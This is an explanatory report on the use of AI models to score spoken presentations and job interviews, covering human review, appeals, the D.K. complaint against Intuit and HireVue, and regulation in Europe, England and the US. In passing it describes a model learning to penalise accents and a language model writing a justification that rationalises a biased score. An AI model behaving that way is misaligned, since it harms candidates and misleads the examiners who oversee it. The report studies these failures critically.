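Reviewing only low-confidence scores will miss some presentations that need a human rater. A model can give a wrong score with high confidence, for example if it has learned to deduct marks for an accent. Human review of a random sample can reveal this bias, even if the confidence measure never flags it, provided the sample includes enough speakers with that accent.

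The engine's confidence doesn't depend on how close an answer is to a pass mark, where an error matters most. If the correlation is 0.80, half the candidates pass and model scores have a standard deviation of 10 marks, the 38% of candidates whom the model places within 5 marks of the pass mark receive about 70% of the wrong results. An examining body that can't have people mark every talk should start with these candidates, in addition to a random sample.

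### Does human review correct a biased model?

Many organisations rely on human review as the main safeguard. In one survey, 80% of those that used AI hiring tools said they didn't reject applicants without human review, according to Kyra Wilson, who led an experiment on how well such review works. The University of Washington reports that 528 Americans in the experiment chose three of five applicants to interview for each of 16 jobs, based on their résumés. Four of the five were equally qualified men, two of them white and two Asian, Black or Hispanic. The fifth was an unqualified applicant, included to disguise the experiment's purpose.

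The participants chose white and non-white applicants at equal rates when they had no recommendations or neutral ones. Wilson and her colleagues then showed them recommendations that favoured one race, supposedly from an AI system. When the bias was moderate, participants' choices followed it, whichever race it favoured. When the bias was so severe that the system recommended only applicants of one race, participants still followed the recommendations about 90% of the time.

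The experiment shows that people who decide fairly on their own can decide unfairly when they see a biased recommendation. The participants were online volunteers judging written applications, so trained examiners with a rubric and a recording might resist the bias better. But the volunteers could compare equally qualified applicants side by side, while an examiner who reviews one talk at a time has less chance of noticing a pattern. Bias fell by 13% when participants first took a test designed to reveal unconscious associations, so training may help, but only a little.

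It is safer for the examiner to mark first and see the model's score afterwards, if at all. Texas does this. The video-grading platform instead shows a reviewer a provisional score to accept or overrule, so the reviewer's approval is weaker evidence that the mark is right.

An examining body can measure how much the model's scores influence reviewers by having two groups mark the same talks, showing the scores to only one group, and comparing their marks. If seeing the scores moves reviewers' marks most of the way towards the model's, the review adds little.

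### Appeals and explanations

A candidate who fails may want to know why and to have someone else review the talk. A real appeal requires an examiner who watches the recording without knowing the first mark, because rerunning the same model on the same file would repeat any mistake or change the score only by chance.

Sir Ian Bauckham, the head of Ofqual, told MPs that the present appeals system would be "complex and difficult" to run if AI had been the primary marker (Sky News, *'Cause for anxiety' over AI being used by students to cheat*, 2026). One difficulty is deciding which other candidates a successful appeal should cover. If an examiner finds that a candidate lost marks because the model misheard a technical term, the same thing has probably happened to others. Williamson asks whether people would have to re-mark every response. Re-marking only the affected responses is cheaper, but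 those candidates would be judged by a slightly different standard from everyone else.

Appeals also correct only mistaken fails, because candidates who passed by mistake don't appeal. When half the candidates pass, mistaken passes are half of the errors, and they have to be found through the random checks.

Automated scores are hard to explain accurately. Williamson cites researchers who studied GPT-4 as a marker of writing and warned that a language model's written justification for its score may rationalise a decision based on a biased feature. Software that estimates which inputs influenced a score can also mislead, because it is often a separate model that only approximates the scoring model. An explanation is more useful if the candidate can check it, for example if it gives the time in the recording at which the speaker contradicted an earlier point. But even a real contradiction may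 not be what lowered the score.

Some philosophers reply that this holds machines to a double standard, since nobody can inspect an examiner's brain either. The philosopher Jocelyn Maclure answers that society doesn't rely on one individual's reasoning, and Williamson applies this answer to marking. Courts have appeals and published reasons because judges are fallible, and exam boards have training, shared standards and second marking for the same reason. The answer is convincing, but it supports institutions more than it supports human markers. A model subject to independent checks could be easier to hold to account than an examiner with no second marker.

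### Candidates whom the model can't score fairly

Correcting a score on appeal comes too late for some disabled candidates, because the exam itself was unsuitable. Hurst argues that oral exams that reward fluency instead of understanding will penalise students who stammer. These candidates may need a different rubric, or a human examiner in place of the model.

A complaint in the United States illustrates how several of these problems can occur together. In March 2025 the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU) filed claims against HireVue and the software company Intuit on behalf of a deaf Indigenous woman identified as D.K. The ACLU's *Complaint of Discrimination* (2025) gives her account. She had worked for Intuit for five tax seasons, earned bonuses every year and become a lead on a team with about 400 tax associates. In 2024 she applied for a promotion, and Intuit asked her to record a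 HireVue interview.

She asked for captions typed by a person. Intuit replied that the software had subtitles, but she found no way to turn them on. She had to use her browser's automatic captions, which made more mistakes. Intuit rejected her, and an email later advised her to give more concise answers and to "practice active listening".

The complaint argues that HireVue's speech recognition probably misheard D.K.'s deaf accent and lowered her score. It cites research in which several recognisers got half the words of deaf and hard-of-hearing speakers wrong, on average. It also describes an earlier episode at Intuit, where software that checked whether staff followed a script gave her low scores because it didn't recognise all her words, even though customers rated her highly. Intuit left the measure unchanged and moved her from phone calls to text chat.

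*AI Screening Systems Face Fresh Scrutiny*, an article by the employment law firm Fisher Phillips, reports that Intuit denied the claims and that HireVue said this hiring process used no AI-backed assessment. If HireVue is right, speech recognition can't have lowered D.K.'s score, although the complaint about captions would remain. D.K. inferred from the feedback's generic wording and the address it came from that it was automated. No outcome appears to be public, and her lawyers' case page, Public Justice's *D.K. v. Intuit/Hirevue*, lists none.

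Whoever is right in this dispute, the applicant could not tell whether a machine had scored her, so she had no sound basis for challenging the score. She also feared that asking to skip the recorded interview would hurt her chances, so she didn't ask. An alternative works only if candidates know about it in advance and the people who decide the result don't hold the choice against them. Examining bodies could offer every candidate a choice between a human examiner and the model, so that choosing the examiner doesn't reveal a disability.

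### When the model changes

Evidence about a scoring model applies only to the version and settings that researchers tested. Williamson cites a study in which lowering the temperature, which was meant to reduce variation, made some models' marks more variable.

A new version of the scoring system can be as accurate as the old one and still change many results. By the arccosine formula, if the two versions' scores correlate at 0.95 and each version passes half the candidates, roughly 10% of candidates would pass under one version and fail under the other.

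Before switching to a new version of a scoring system, an examining body should rescore a fixed set of past talks with both the old and new versions and count how many results change, in total and for each group of speakers. The set should include talks that several experts have marked, so that the body can tell whether the changes are improvements. It should also include talks that test known weaknesses, such as recordings with background noise and speeches that coached candidates might give.

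Automated scores also need checking when the topic is new. Researchers who study automated scoring of short written answers recommend that humans mark a sample from every exam, even when the model has done well on many earlier questions, because accuracy varies from one question to the next. They admit that this removes much of the saving from automation.

### The rules in Europe

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, classifies AI systems as high-risk if they decide educational admissions, evaluate what people have learned, or select or evaluate job applicants. This would include systems that score presentations at a university or in a vocational course, as well as those that score job interviews.

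Providers of high-risk systems must manage risks, document the system, keep logs, meet standards of accuracy and make human oversight possible. The people who oversee the system must be able to recognise their own tendency to rely on it too much, the problem seen in the résumé experiment.

These duties don't apply yet. The EU has postponed them for systems of this kind from August 2026 to 2 December 2027, according to *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published*, a summary by the law firm Cuatrecasas. The EU delayed them because technical standards and national authorities were not ready, according to *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which made the change.

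The same regulation removes an obstacle to fairness tests. An examining body can't check whether its scores are fair to disabled speakers or ethnic minorities without knowing which candidates belong to these groups, and European law restricts the use of data on disability and ethnicity. The Act already let providers of high-risk systems use such data to detect and correct bias, where strictly necessary and under safeguards. The regulation extends this permission to organisations that use the systems, which would include examining bodies and employers.

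Since February 2025, the Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in workplaces and educational institutions, except for medical or safety reasons. The ban covers using a speaker's pitch, smile or gestures to conclude that the speaker is nervous or excited, but not merely measuring them.

Presentation rubrics can bring automated scoring close to what the Act prohibits. The widely used American rubric (PSCR) rewards a voice that is "enthusiastic" and penalises "nervous" gestures, so a model that reports those qualities from a recording appears to breach the ban. A model that predicts a mark for vocal expression directly from pitch does not label any emotion, but it may have been trained on marks that raters based on how enthusiastic the speaker seemed. It is unclear how regulators would treat such a model. Examining bodies can reduce the risk by rewording the criteria to describe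 what an audience can observe, such as variation in pitch and volume, and by having raters mark accordingly.

In England, a model may not be the only marker of a regulated qualification. Ofqual (2024) explains that its rules require human judgement in marking, and that bias, inaccuracy or a lack of transparency could make the results unfair. Gateway Qualifications' *AI not permitted as the sole marker of learners’ work* points out that Ofqual's rules define an assessor as "a person", which for now rules out a model as sole marker. In *Using AI in marking* (2026), Ofqual calls AI promising for checking and training human markers but "nowhere near ready" to take over high-stakes marking. Ofqual updated its policy in July 2026 and stated that its approach "remains the same", in a notice republished in BATOD's *Update to Ofqual’s approach to regulating the use of artificial intelligence*. The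 rule covers qualifications such as A levels and many vocational certificates, but not job interviews or the marks universities give for their own degrees.

The industry would like to move faster. In *The eAA responds to Ofqual's AI update*, the e-Assessment Association, a trade body, argues that human markers get tired and drift from the standard, so the test should be whether AI makes the whole process better. It cites a project in which AI agreed with benchmark marks more than 91% of the time and people handled the less certain answers. The argument is reasonable, but the figure supports it only weakly. The association doesn't name the project or describe the task, and if most answers deserve the same mark, even a useless program can reach a high rate of agreement.

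### The rules in the United States

American law here comes mostly from general bans on discrimination. D.K.'s complaint relies on the Americans with Disabilities Act, Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 and Colorado's anti-discrimination law. The disability act covers selection tests that tend to screen out disabled people and requires employers to make reasonable adjustments for applicants. D.K. also claims that HireVue shares legal responsibility with the employer because it acts as an employment agency or as the employer's agent. If that argument succeeds, companies that sell scoring software could no longer leave all the legal risk to their customers.

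A few states and cities have added rules specifically for automated hiring. Since 2020, Illinois has required employers who use AI to analyze video interviews to tell applicants beforehand, explain how the AI works and what it evaluates, and get their consent. New York City has enforced its own law since 2023. Employers who rely heavily on an automated tool must tell candidates and publish the results of an independent bias audit less than a year old.

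For a tool that gives scores, the New York audit compares the share of each group that scores above the median. If 50% of one group and 40% of another score above it, the ratio is 0.80. The ratio is easy to calculate but, like a comparison of average scores, doesn't show whether a gap comes from bias or from a real difference in skill. The audit covers sex, race and ethnicity but not disability, so it would not have revealed the problem D.K. alleges.

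These hiring laws don't cover certification exams as such. Much of the detailed guidance on those exams comes from professional standards, which have no legal force of their own. According to the *Standards for Educational and Psychological Testing* and the ETS guide, scores should be backed by evidence that they are valid for their particular use. A general validation study of a company's scoring engine would not be enough for a particular presentation exam, because the engine may work well for one task or group of candidates and badly for another. Guidelines from the International Test Commission and the Association of Test Publishers, which Williamson summarises, list five arrangements from fully automated to fully human marking.
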